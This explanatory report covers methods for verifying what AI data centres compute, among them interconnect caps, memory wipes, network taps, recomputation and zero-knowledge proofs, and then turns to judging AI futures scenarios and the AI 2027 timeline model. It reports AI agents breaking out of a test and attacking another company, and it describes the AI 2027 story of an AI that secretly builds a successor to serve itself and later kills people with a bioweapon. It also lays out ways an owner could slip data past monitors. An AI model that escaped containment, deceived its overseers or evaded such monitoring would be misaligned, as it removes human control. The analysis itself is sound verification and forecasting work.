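Security features in some chips can already prove that the chip has loaded the expected model and that nobody has altered the code. But *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that relying on these features means trusting whoever designed and made the chip and manages its encryption keys. Chinese inspectors checking Nvidia chips, for example, would have to trust an American company. Current versions also aren't generally practical for frontier models, whose weights can take up several terabytes.

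A power meter can show how heavily a chip is being used, but it is weak evidence of what the chip is computing. In one demonstration, an AI wrote a genuine training run whose power use, plotted over time, roughly traced the outline of a reclining man.

### Limits on data flow

To train a large model, a company runs many copies of it on different data. After each step, which takes roughly ten seconds, the copies combine their changes by exchanging an update about as large as the model itself. Copies that serve customers don't need to exchange updates. They receive questions and send back answers, which take up very little space.

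Inspectors can use this difference by limiting how much data leaves each rack, a cabinet of closely connected chips. Racks usually have a fast internal network for exchanging updates and a slower one for questions and answers. Plan A would physically remove the fast one. The slower one would also need a cap, because it can carry roughly a terabyte per second, perhaps a quarter as much as the fast one.

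A cap of 10 megabytes per second would still allow normal commercial use. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a rack of 72 chips, each producing 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, sends about 1.4 megabytes per second. Training sends far more data. An update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, is one terabyte, which would take 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send under the cap. If a training step takes ten seconds without the cap, ordinary training would become about 10,000 times slower.

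Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training sent about a gigabyte per second between the servers, while a chatbot sent about 10 kilobytes per second, 100,000 times less. They proposed a cap of one megabyte per second for this small system. Text, image and video generation all stayed below it, though image generation reached about 700 kilobytes per second.

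They also tried DiLoCo, a published training method in which servers work separately and combine their results only occasionally. It reduced the data sent between the servers from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The researchers conclude that the cap still works against this method. At one megabyte per second, sending 100 gigabytes would take another 28 hours.

The developers of a larger model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, compressed its updates 146-fold and exchanged them only every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a model with a trillion weights, each update would take about 46 minutes to send after five minutes of training. Training would then be only about ten times slower, instead of 10,000 times. The cap might slow training more than this, because Covenant-72B used only 20 copies and a frontier data centre would need thousands. But a cap alone proves only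 that a site isn't training in the usual way.

How far governments need to slow AI training depends on how many chips they have missed. The covert project modelled for *AI 2040* has 0.25 per cent of the world's computing power. Once the declared chips train more than 400 times slower than they could, the covert project is the greater danger, and slowing the declared chips further gains little. A tenfold slowdown is far below that threshold.

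The cap reveals very little. Inspectors learn how much data moves and when, so they can tell how busy a site is but not what it sends its customers. The cap is also cheap and should hardly slow down inference. Its main drawback is that it slows the loading of new models. An approved model with a trillion weights is as large as an update, so it would also take 28 hours to load under the cap. Sites would need a faster, supervised way to load approved models. They might also need a higher limit for incoming data if many customers wanted AIs to watch video or control robots.

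In the test, the servers reported their own traffic. If rival governments were checking each other, inspectors would want to use their own meters and would have to make sure that no cable bypassed the meters.

### Memory wipes

A rack that trains a model slowly has to store its progress somewhere. If inspectors have the rack's memory erased regularly and let the owner reload only approved models, it loses any progress it hasn't sent elsewhere. With hourly wipes and a cap of 10 megabytes per second on outgoing data, at most 36 gigabytes could leave between wipes. That is less than 4 per cent of a full update, but more than an entire update compressed with the method Covenant-72B's developers used.

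To check the owner's claim that the memory is empty, the inspectors give the owner a recipe for a huge set of numbers that fills it completely, then ask for the numbers at a few random places. If the rack returns them correctly, it must have stored them, so it had no room for anything else. The numbers have to be slow to calculate, because otherwise the owner could keep only the recipe and work out each answer when asked.

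The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design has tried this, as samdorey reports in *Memory Wipes*. In its set-up, the rack has a thousandth of a second to answer. The processor can do 40.9 million of the necessary calculations per second, or 40,900 before the deadline. Amodo arranged the numbers so that recovering a missing number takes at least 65,536 calculations, more than the processor can do in time.

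This security takes a lot of computation, because most of the calculations only produce intermediate numbers that are not stored. Amodo found that filling 130 gibibytes in the simplest way would take 9.1 trillion calculations and about 61 hours. It then divided the memory into smaller blocks that the machine could fill in parallel, and estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system this way would take 43 minutes, excluding the disks.

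Disks are much slower. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive took about 95 minutes to fill, and 15 terabytes at that speed would take about 24 hours. The 24-hour figure people quote for a memory wipe comes from this calculation. It was extrapolated from one drive rather than measured on a whole rack, and writing to several drives at once might reduce it.

Estimates of how much a wipe leaves behind differ widely. Amodo expects less than one gibibyte to go unwiped, mostly to hold the operating system that the machine needs to carry out the wipe. An outside reader of Amodo's figures calculated over 100 terabytes per rack by counting spare disk space that the computer can't normally reach. Amodo hasn't measured this total. If it is right, a rack could keep about 100 copies of a trillion-weight model through a wipe, and the wipe would prove almost nothing. Keeping the disks outside the racks would solve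 most of this problem and the delay as well.

The inspectors see only numbers they could have calculated themselves, so a wipe reveals none of the owner's secrets. However, work stops during a wipe. A 43-minute wipe once a day takes up 3 per cent of the time, but one after every hour of work would take up over 40 per cent. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* includes wipes every few minutes in a set of stricter measures that could probably gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. Amodo's method is still much too slow to wipe that often.

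### Network taps and recomputation

A cap measures how much data leaves a rack, while a tap records the data itself in a form that the inspectors can't read. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap turns the passing data into hashes, short strings that work like fingerprints. The inspectors receive the hashes and the owner keeps the data. If the inspectors later ask for the data behind a hash, the owner can't substitute something else, because its hash wouldn't match.

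The next step is to repeat some of the computations. In Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, this happens in a sealed environment inside the owner's building. The owner supplies the data for a random sample of hashes. Machines that the inspectors trust and machines that the owner trusts each check that the declared model is on the approved list and that it produces the recorded answers when run on the recorded questions. If all the checks pass, the inspectors learn little beyond that result.

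Nobody knows how to make a chip that both sides would trust, but this design doesn't need one. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The parts that both sides have to trust in this design are optical, such as a splitter that copies the traffic. Such a splitter can be two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

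Inspectors can catch large-scale cheating by repeating a small random sample of the work, just as they can sample lists of declared chips. If they check each computation with probability *p*, they catch at least one of *k* false ones with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If the sealed environment has 1 per cent of the site's computing power and is a tenth as efficient, it can repeat one computation in 1,000, so *p* is 0.001. The inspectors would then have a 63 per cent chance of catching an owner who ran 1,000 false computations, and a 95 per cent chance at 3,000.

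A training run on a trillion tokens would be small by current standards. If the rules limited each computation to a million tokens, the run would need a million computations. If inspectors sampled one computation in a thousand at random, the chance that they sampled none from the run would be 0.999^1,000,000, which is effectively zero. This result depends on the inspectors choosing their sample after the owner has handed over the hashes, and on their being able to recognise a false computation.

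Recomputation can produce false alarms too. Computers round numbers, so the same calculation can give slightly different results if a chip adds them in a different order. Developers can force a fixed order, which the American company Thinking Machines says reduces performance by about 5 per cent, but faulty hardware could still cause a mismatch. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest workload in a million failed by accident, inspectors checking three million a day would get three alarms daily and would have to decide whether each was a fault or cheating. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate. Otherwise an owner could dismiss real cheating as a malfunction, or a nervous government could leave the agreement because of a malfunction.

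The inspectors' machines in the sealed environment have access to the owner's secrets, so the owner has to control what information leaves it. If the two sides could limit leaks to 1,000 bits per second, copying a trillion-weight model would take about 250 years, but copying a one-megabyte description of a new algorithm would take just over two hours. Total transparency has a practical advantage here, because Plan A would already have made most such algorithms public, though customers' messages would still be at risk.

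The taps themselves should be affordable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the data centre, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Optical taps on the internal network would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent, or $20 million to $150 million for the same site.

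Tapping the external links may be enough in principle, since every instruction and result has to cross them. But an owner might hide information in the timing of messages or in their technical headers, so internal taps would be a useful second defence. The copper wires inside racks are the hardest connections to tap, and Cankaya expects the equipment for them to need at least a year's work before anyone could start manufacturing it.

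### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a computation correctly without revealing its contents. The owner of a data centre would first give inspectors a hash of an approved model, and could then prove that a particular answer came from that model without showing them the weights. Inspectors would get much of what recomputation offers without needing machines that could see the owner's secrets.

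The usual objection to cryptographic methods is that they need too much computation. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. In an informal experiment with tiny models, proving that a model had produced one token took over a million times as long as producing it. At that rate, proving every token from one data centre would take more than a million data centres.

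Inspectors can ask for proofs of only a sample of results, just as they can recompute only a sample. If the owner sets aside 0.1 per cent of its computing power and a proof takes a million times as much computing power as the original computation, it can prove one token in a billion (0.001 ÷ 1,000,000). The owner commits to all its results before the inspectors choose which ones it has to prove.

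| Chance of catching the owner | False computations if inspectors check 1 in 1,000 | False computations if inspectors check 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 100 | About 100 million |
| 63% | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 95% | 3,000 | 3 billion |
| 99.99% | 9,200 | 9.2 billion |

Plan A rejected these proofs as too expensive. In August 2026, someone who had worked on its verification proposals admitted to wrongly assuming that the owner would have to prove every token.

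A billion false tokens, at two bytes each, would carry only about two gigabytes of hidden information. The first published estimate of how much a data centre's owner could hide was roughly this, but it turned out to be much too low.

The experts the Plan A contributor consulted said that a proof for one token also had to cover all the tokens before it. With 10,000 earlier tokens on average, each proof would take 10,000 times more computation. The person who made the estimate replied that the owner could instead prove a single step, using stored results from earlier steps as inputs, as long as it had already committed to their hashes. But this exposed a mistake in the estimate, because a false step could carry data out through all the intermediate results as well as the token. For Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, these results total around 30 kilobytes per step, so a billion false steps could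 carry about 30 terabytes.

Proving the whole context each time wouldn't help much, because the owner could then prove only one token in 10 trillion. At two bytes each, 10 trillion false tokens would carry 20 terabytes. Either way, the corrected figure is about 10,000 times the original.

It may still be tolerable, because 30 terabytes shared among 1,000 racks is 30 gigabytes each, or about one compressed update like Covenant-72B's. That is far too little for a large training run, and the owner would already have a 63 per cent chance of being caught. A bigger worry is that the proofs might not be sound. Some earlier proof systems had design errors that let people prove false statements without anyone noticing. The informal experiment also hid only the weights, so it would have revealed the model's design.

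### How ready the methods are

None of these methods is ready for a treaty. According to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo Design is building a pilot system that uses network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It has separate projects on hashing traffic, designing taps, analysing power use and wiping memory.

Amodo also publishes a status report on the field. According to the summary of that report in Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the underlying algorithms have made significant progress, but almost everything else needed for a working system has not. Security for the recomputation servers, reporting, physical audits and ways to confirm that taps are correctly installed are all behind schedule. Nobody has started systematic attempts to break recomputation.

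Lucid, a startup, is trying to fill part of this gap with an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. It plans to install several kinds of check on two servers with eight H100s each, while the servers do real work. The institute will decide how to attack the checks without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the results will be published even if the checks fail. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips aren't a frontier cluster, that nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000 chips, and that the result won't be good enough for a treaty.

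This is a tight schedule for Plan A, which allows about six months in 2029 to convert existing data centres. Cankaya wants equipment that inspectors can install in weeks or months, for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1 per cent. The estimates for taps meet the cost target. But the overall design is a working draft, which Cankaya published partly so that engineers could point out its flaws.

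Governments that wanted to act before the equipment was ready could combine a cap on data flow with whistleblower programmes, interviews and a ban on bringing new hardware into the building. This would make an ordinary training run difficult and risky, but a patient government might still train a model if it had found a method that needs little communication.

### What counts as training

Even perfect recomputation shows only that a site ran the program it declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* leaves regulators to decide which programs to allow. Somebody still has to judge whether a program is training a model, and Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no automatic test can do this correctly for every possible program.

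Plan A's contributor would avoid the problem by listing approved models and approved code for running them. Running anything else would break the rules, whether or not it was training. The rule is clear, but companies often improve the code that runs their models, so regulators would have to examine a steady stream of new versions. Inspectors would also have to see enough of the code to know that the owner was using an approved version.

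Another approach limits the size of each computation. Researchers call a workload compartmentalised if it divides into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. Answering a question fits this description. Given a fixed model, a computer can reproduce an answer from the conversation alone, which takes up about two megabytes even at a million tokens. Reproducing one training step requires the current state of the whole training run, which one of the researchers estimates at 10 to 20 terabytes for Kimi K3, or 5 to 10 million times as much data. Inspectors could enforce a limit between these two sizes without reading any code, though outsiders haven't yet confirmed that the method is secure.

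The gap could narrow quickly if customers wanted an assistant to keep its intermediate results from one conversation to the next. At 30 kilobytes per token, the results for a million tokens take up 30 gigabytes. If inspectors allowed inputs that large, a training step would need only about 300 to 700 times as much data as a permitted computation.

Training also uses more and more inference. In reinforcement learning, a model runs inference to produce many attempts at a task, and the developer trains it on the ones that worked. A declared data centre could therefore pass every check while supplying training material to a covert project elsewhere. Because the attempts would have to come from an approved model rather than the one in training, the list of approved models would limit the damage but not prevent it.

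Continual learning would remove the distinction between training a model and serving customers, since a model that learns from each customer is being trained while it serves them. The ban on continual learning in *AI 2040* therefore helps the inspectors as well as the regulators. Without the ban, inspectors would need a rule about how much a model may change after approval, and a way to measure that change.

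## Judging whether a scenario is plausible

A scenario is plausible if it could happen, given what people know now, and probable if it is likely to happen. A fair coin could plausibly land heads ten times in a row, but the chance is about one in 1,000. Readers of AI scenarios easily confuse the two, because a story in which every step makes sense feels likely as a whole.

### How chances multiply

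Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Even a reader who finds every step convincing should therefore think the story is about twice as likely not to happen as to happen. With ten such steps, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

If 80 per cent is each step's chance considered on its own, the story's chance depends on how the steps are related. If a single cause produces all five, they happen together or not at all, and the story has an 80 per cent chance. If the steps make each other less likely, the chance could be as low as zero.

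In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland expects superintelligence to follow quickly if AI automates coding early, because early success would suggest that AI needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than people thought. In an invented example, early automation has a 20 per cent chance, and a fast takeoff to superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance overall but a 60 per cent chance if automation comes early. The chance of both is then 12 per cent, whereas someone who treated the two steps as independent would get 6 per cent.

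Lifland says the team tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions in *AI 2027*, then filled in details that it knew were individually unlikely. For example, it gave the AIs a particular set of goals that he recalls rating at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent likely. He also thinks a misaligned AI in control of the world would be less than 50 per cent likely to kill everyone, though that is what happens in the race ending. Every detailed story is improbable, so the improbability of *AI 2027* as written isn't much of an objection to it. It is more useful to ask how likely its main features are, such as a very fast takeoff with AIs that nobody has managed to align.

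A story made only of likely steps can also be unlikely. Lifland imagines a 3 per cent chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any single month is that nothing does, but the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52 per cent. He thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few of these events, and Harms similarly complains that it is too smooth. But critics could have pointed to any event he added as improbable.

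Some scenarios shouldn't have probabilities. The Government Office for Science combined six uncertainties into five futures that are not mutually exclusive, and it expects the real future to contain elements of each. So it is a mistake to ask which one will happen, and their chances don't need to add up to 100 per cent.

### Why detail is convincing

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, a study of how people judge combined events. In one experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and chose whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

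Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent in the first group and 0.47 per cent in the second. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break in relations, so they found it easier to imagine. But relations could also break down for other reasons, so the two events together had to be less likely than the suspension alone.

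Branching scenarios give a cause for every event, which can lead readers to mistake a more detailed story for a more likely one. In *AI 2027*, a vote to slow down seems more believable because a whistleblower has leaked a memo, but a vote prompted by a leak is less likely than a vote for any reason.

Reading several vivid scenarios can make each seem too likely, even when they contradict one another. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes experiments in which specialists and informed non-specialists judged possible futures for Canada and Japan, such as Quebec leaving Canada. Imagining in detail how the different futures might come about led them to raise their estimates for many futures at once, until the probabilities of futures that excluded one another added up to more than 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the open-minded forecasters Tetlock called "foxes".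 Their willingness to believe unfamiliar stories usually helped them predict better than the "hedgehogs" with one big idea, but it made them more prone to this error.

Suppose a forecaster gives three futures chances of 60, 25 and 15 per cent, then raises them to 65, 40 and 30 after reading a detailed account of each. The total is now 135, so she divides each by 1.35 and gets 48, 30 and 22. The first future has lost 12 points, although she has learned no new facts. She can guard against this by writing down her estimates before she reads and changing them only for evidence she can name.

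AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns that writers who work out a scenario in painstaking detail can also come to overestimate how plausible it is, because it becomes easier to imagine than the scenarios they haven't written.

### Checking that the assumptions fit together

An analyst can test whether a scenario is internally consistent without knowing how likely it is. In cross-impact balance, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, the analyst scores how strongly each assumption supports or hinders the others, typically from −3 to +3. A scenario is consistent if each assumption gets at least as much support from the others as any alternative to it would.

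The scores below are invented. A positive number favours the first outcome in the column heading and a negative number favours the second.

| If this is true | Fast (+) or gradual (−) AI progress | Alarmed (+) or calm (−) public | Race (+) or agreement (−) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | | +2 | +2 |
| Gradual progress | | −2 | −2 |
| Alarmed public | −1 | | −1 |
| Calm public | +1 | | +1 |
| Race | +3 | +1 | |
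| Agreement | −3 | −1 | |

One possible future combines fast progress, an alarmed public and a race, and resembles *AI 2027* just before the committee votes. The alarm and the race give progress a score of −1 + 3 = +2, which favours fast progress. Fast progress and the race give the public a score of +3, which favours alarm. Fast progress and the alarm give relations between the countries a score of 2 − 1 = +1, which favours a race. All three assumptions therefore pass. Of the other seven possible futures, only the one with gradual progress, a calm public and an agreement also passes.

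Now suppose the analyst decides that public alarm pushes governments much harder towards an agreement, with a score of −3 instead of −1. Relations then score 2 − 3 = −1, so the race no longer fits. Judging by the scores, the countries would instead reach an agreement, which would slow AI down and calm the public. In this example, whether a world like that of *AI 2027* is consistent therefore depends on one guess about how much voters influence governments.

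The method helps find such guesses, but it can't show that they are right. One consistent future may be much more likely than another.

The Centre for Future Generations made simpler checks of this kind for its scenarios. It started with nine yes-or-no assumptions, which give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It then rejected every combination containing a pair or triplet of assumptions that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. The four rules it gives as examples would alone reduce the 512 combinations to 210.

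One rule excludes an arms race between America and China if AI can't yet automate AI research. CFG argues that governments wouldn't make AI a national security priority without the rapid gains that automation would bring. But they might do so earlier if they expected those gains. Another rule excludes futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG says this is "not because it is unlikely" but because policymakers need scenarios about misuse more, so a future's absence from the set isn't evidence that it is implausible.

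### Precedents and unfamiliar futures

A scenario can be consistent and still be unrealistic, so judging its plausibility also takes evidence from outside the story. In *Plausibility Indications in Future Scenarios* (2013), Arnim Wiek and colleagues propose, broadly, checking whether something like each part of a scenario has already happened, is happening somewhere now, or has at least been shown to be possible in principle.

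Some parts of *AI 2027* meet this standard better than others. States have stolen industrial secrets for centuries, so the theft of a model has precedents. An AI exceeding its permissions also has one, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company in July 2026. AI already does part of AI research, so full automation would extend something that is already happening. An AI that secretly builds its successor to serve itself, and then helps to run two governments, has no real precedent. That part rests mostly on arguments about how training shapes goals.

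A reader who insisted on precedents would reject any truly new future, and AI might produce one. In *Plausibility and Probability in Scenario Planning* (2014), Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin draw attention to the value of discomfort. People tend to find a future plausible if it resembles what they already expect, so a scenario that every reader accepts at once may not teach them much. Readers who find a scenario uncomfortable have good reason to check whether they have an argument against it or simply find it strange, though their discomfort isn't evidence that the scenario is true.

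### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project recommends asking two questions at every stage of a story written to test a policy. The first is "what happens next?" The second is whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing.

For example, politicians often suggest retraining workers who lose their jobs to new technology. That has worked when the technology created jobs that only people could do. But if AI can do any office job, a plausible scenario needs to include where the retrained workers go and how long it takes before robots can do those jobs too. Similarly, a plan to beat China to advanced AI needs to include what America does with its lead. The essay quotes the writer Gwern, who asks whether the winner would hack or bomb rival projects, sell them the technology, or just enjoy a year of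 economic growth before they caught up.

The method can also show that a sensible policy doesn't address the main problem. A law that makes developers pay for the harm their AIs cause might prevent some reckless product launches, but it would do little to help OpenBrain's committee, which has to choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead. The AI Futures Project accepts that such a law could still be worthwhile as part of a larger package.

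The authors found a fault in their plan this way. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could automate coding, then realised that much of the technology for checking a pause didn't exist. So they added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it.

According to AXRP, the *AI 2027* team spent some time trying to write a slowdown ending in which people had more than two or three months to solve alignment, but they couldn't find believable politics for it. That is some evidence that a longer slowdown would be hard to get, although it could also mean that they hadn't thought of the right story. Their later scenario, *AI 2040*, assumes a government that makes good choices, which removes much of the difficulty.

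A commenter on the essay objects that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, so a world in equilibrium could be less realistic than one out of equilibrium. The essay allows for this but asks writers to give a reason whenever someone acts against their own interests. It treats scrutiny as a minimum standard, much as a city might require a blueprint with every construction bid. The blueprints help the city reject bad bids but don't show which bid is best.

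### The model behind the year 2027

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines the code that the scenario's authors published to support its dates.

The code estimates when an AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of its two methods uses time horizons, which are measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An 80 per cent time horizon of one hour means an AI succeeds at 80 per cent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In early 2025, the longest 80 per cent horizon of any AI was about 15 minutes.

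The forecasters assumed that the horizon's first doubling would take 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to every doubling taking equally long and to each taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the doublings get shorter, the first *n* take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months. This total never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* gets, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029.

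The forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Lifland chose 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching those horizons from 15 minutes takes about 10 and 16 doublings, respectively. The table leaves out the speedup the authors expected from AIs helping with research.

| How the horizon grows | Time to reach 1.5 months | Time to reach 10 years | Time to become infinite |
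|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

With shrinking doublings, the choice between 1.5 months and 10 years hardly matters. titotal points out that the starting point hardly matters either, because a model that began with a horizon of a nanosecond would still reach infinity on the same date. The 10 per cent by which each doubling time shrinks matters a great deal, since the horizon would take 90 months to become infinite at 5 per cent and 30 months at 15 per cent. In the original model, the 10 per cent was a fixed value with no uncertainty.

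METR's data couldn't settle the question. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the 11 data points, and both matched the data almost equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months in that year. With six curves and a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data, titotal could produce forecasts for the superhuman coder that ranged from less than a year away to never.

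The forecasters preferred their second method, which began with the date when AI would beat the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, which gave a date between early 2026 and early 2027, but the code instead used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors had also publicised a graph that didn't come from the model.

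Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments, thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth and promised to explain how they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates. But they disputed that the conclusion was wrong. They said that nobody could yet test every important part of such a model against data, that forecasters should adjust a calculation when they have good reason to, and that theirs was still the best timeline model available.

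Lifland had already revised the model by then. The new version treated the 10 per cent as uncertain and gave medians of 2029 and 2030 for the two methods, with a 25 to 40 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. The forecasters said that without built-in acceleration the chance would be significantly lower, but still above 10 per cent. *The practical value of flawed models* describes independently setting the acceleration to about zero when trying out the code, because the acceleration looked suspicious. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* agrees with much of the criticism but says that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

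The central disagreement, over accelerating growth in the horizon, has continued. Lifland's newer model gives acceleration a probability of about 90 per cent, twice as much as the original did. He told AXRP that growth has to accelerate at some point because AIs will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. He also thinks an AI that can do a 100-year task needs few new skills to do a 500-year one. titotal replied that under the original assumptions the horizon would at one stage grow from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks, with no explanation of what had improved so much in that time.

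Lifland's argument is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish when acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the date depends on both. He admits that the shape of the curve is one of the model's biggest limitations.

However, the team chose the story's date before it had a timeline model. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was 2027 and METR had not yet published its time horizons. By the time the model existed, moving the events by a year would have taken a lot of rewriting. The team used the model mostly to explain and check a judgement it had already made. titotal's criticism therefore shows that the calculations gave 2027 less independent support than many readers would have assumed from the graphs, but it does little to show that 2027 was impossible.

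### Whether the defenders stand still

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputes how humanity dies in the scenario rather than its dates. He thinks the race ending gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about the same. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and a world with such medicine should be better at stopping a biological attack in 2030.

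He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would reduce it 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 15 others if nobody is immune, so these measures would bring the average below one and outbreaks would die out. Constant genetic sequencing of the air could also reveal an unfamiliar germ before it spread quietly around the world, as the AI's weapon does in the story.

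Buterin thinks a good chance that the attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a comfortable position, though he doesn't claim that people would easily win such a war. He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. He expects AI to help developers find bugs before attackers do, and he thinks a person could have their own loyal AI to point out manipulation.

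His argument depends on who controls the defences. He says himself that local authorities must run them, and that the leading AI must not be able to hack them all and must not persuade people that the defences are unnecessary. In the race ending, the second most powerful AI is part of the plot, so it won't install air filters to protect people.

The objection is strong against the bioweapon but weaker against the earlier loss of control. The AXRP interview supports this reading, since Lifland treats the bioweapon as one specific method and thinks the outcome is settled once everyone defers to misaligned AIs. Buterin makes a better point about the years before that. If several independent groups have AIs nearly as good as the leader's, they can build defences while the leader's AI is still weak enough to stop. The authors could answer that a fast takeoff leaves no time for this, but the speed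 of takeoff is itself disputed. Buterin says his case gets stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

*AI 2027* contains enough numbers to be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compared how fast each measure was moving with the pace in its own scenario. A score of 100 per cent means that reality kept pace, and 50 per cent that it moved half as fast. Overall, the group put progress at about 65 per cent of the forecast pace.

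| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall score depends on how the results are combined. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. But seven of the 15 are about computing power, so the self-assessment averages by category instead. This method gives a lower score, and choosing it makes the self-assessment more credible.

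Part of the shortfall arose because the AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. METR later ran a randomised trial with experienced software developers and found that AI tools made them slower. The AI Futures Project now thinks the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had assumed for the beginning of that year.

The faulty graph mattered because the score for time horizons depends on which forecast is used for comparison. Progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 66 per cent of the pace in the graph that the authors had publicised.

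The scenario places the takeoff in 2027. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected investment in computing power and staff to grow more slowly by then, so they moved these dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent. With the same scaling and no adjustment for slower investment growth, the takeoff would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028.

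Revenue has grown faster than that. A comment on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the authors, says that revenue has pulled further ahead of the forecast since the grading and that valuations are about on track. The scenario gave the leading company $55 billion in annualised revenue by 2026. In September 2026 Axios reported a higher figure from unnamed sources in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*.

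The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved back towards its original date. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder forward to mid-2028, and its second-quarter update brought the group's dates slightly closer again. A newer update has apparently gone further. Zvi disagrees with it in *Quickly, There's No Time*, giving less than a 50 per cent chance that AI research is fully automated in 2027, which implies that the AI Futures Project gives more.

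### What a good record can't show

Kokotajlo already had a good reputation as a forecaster because of his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got almost everything right, with three exceptions: America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024 as he predicted; AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025; and the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen. This record is a good reason to take his next forecast seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether he is right about the endings of *AI 2027*.

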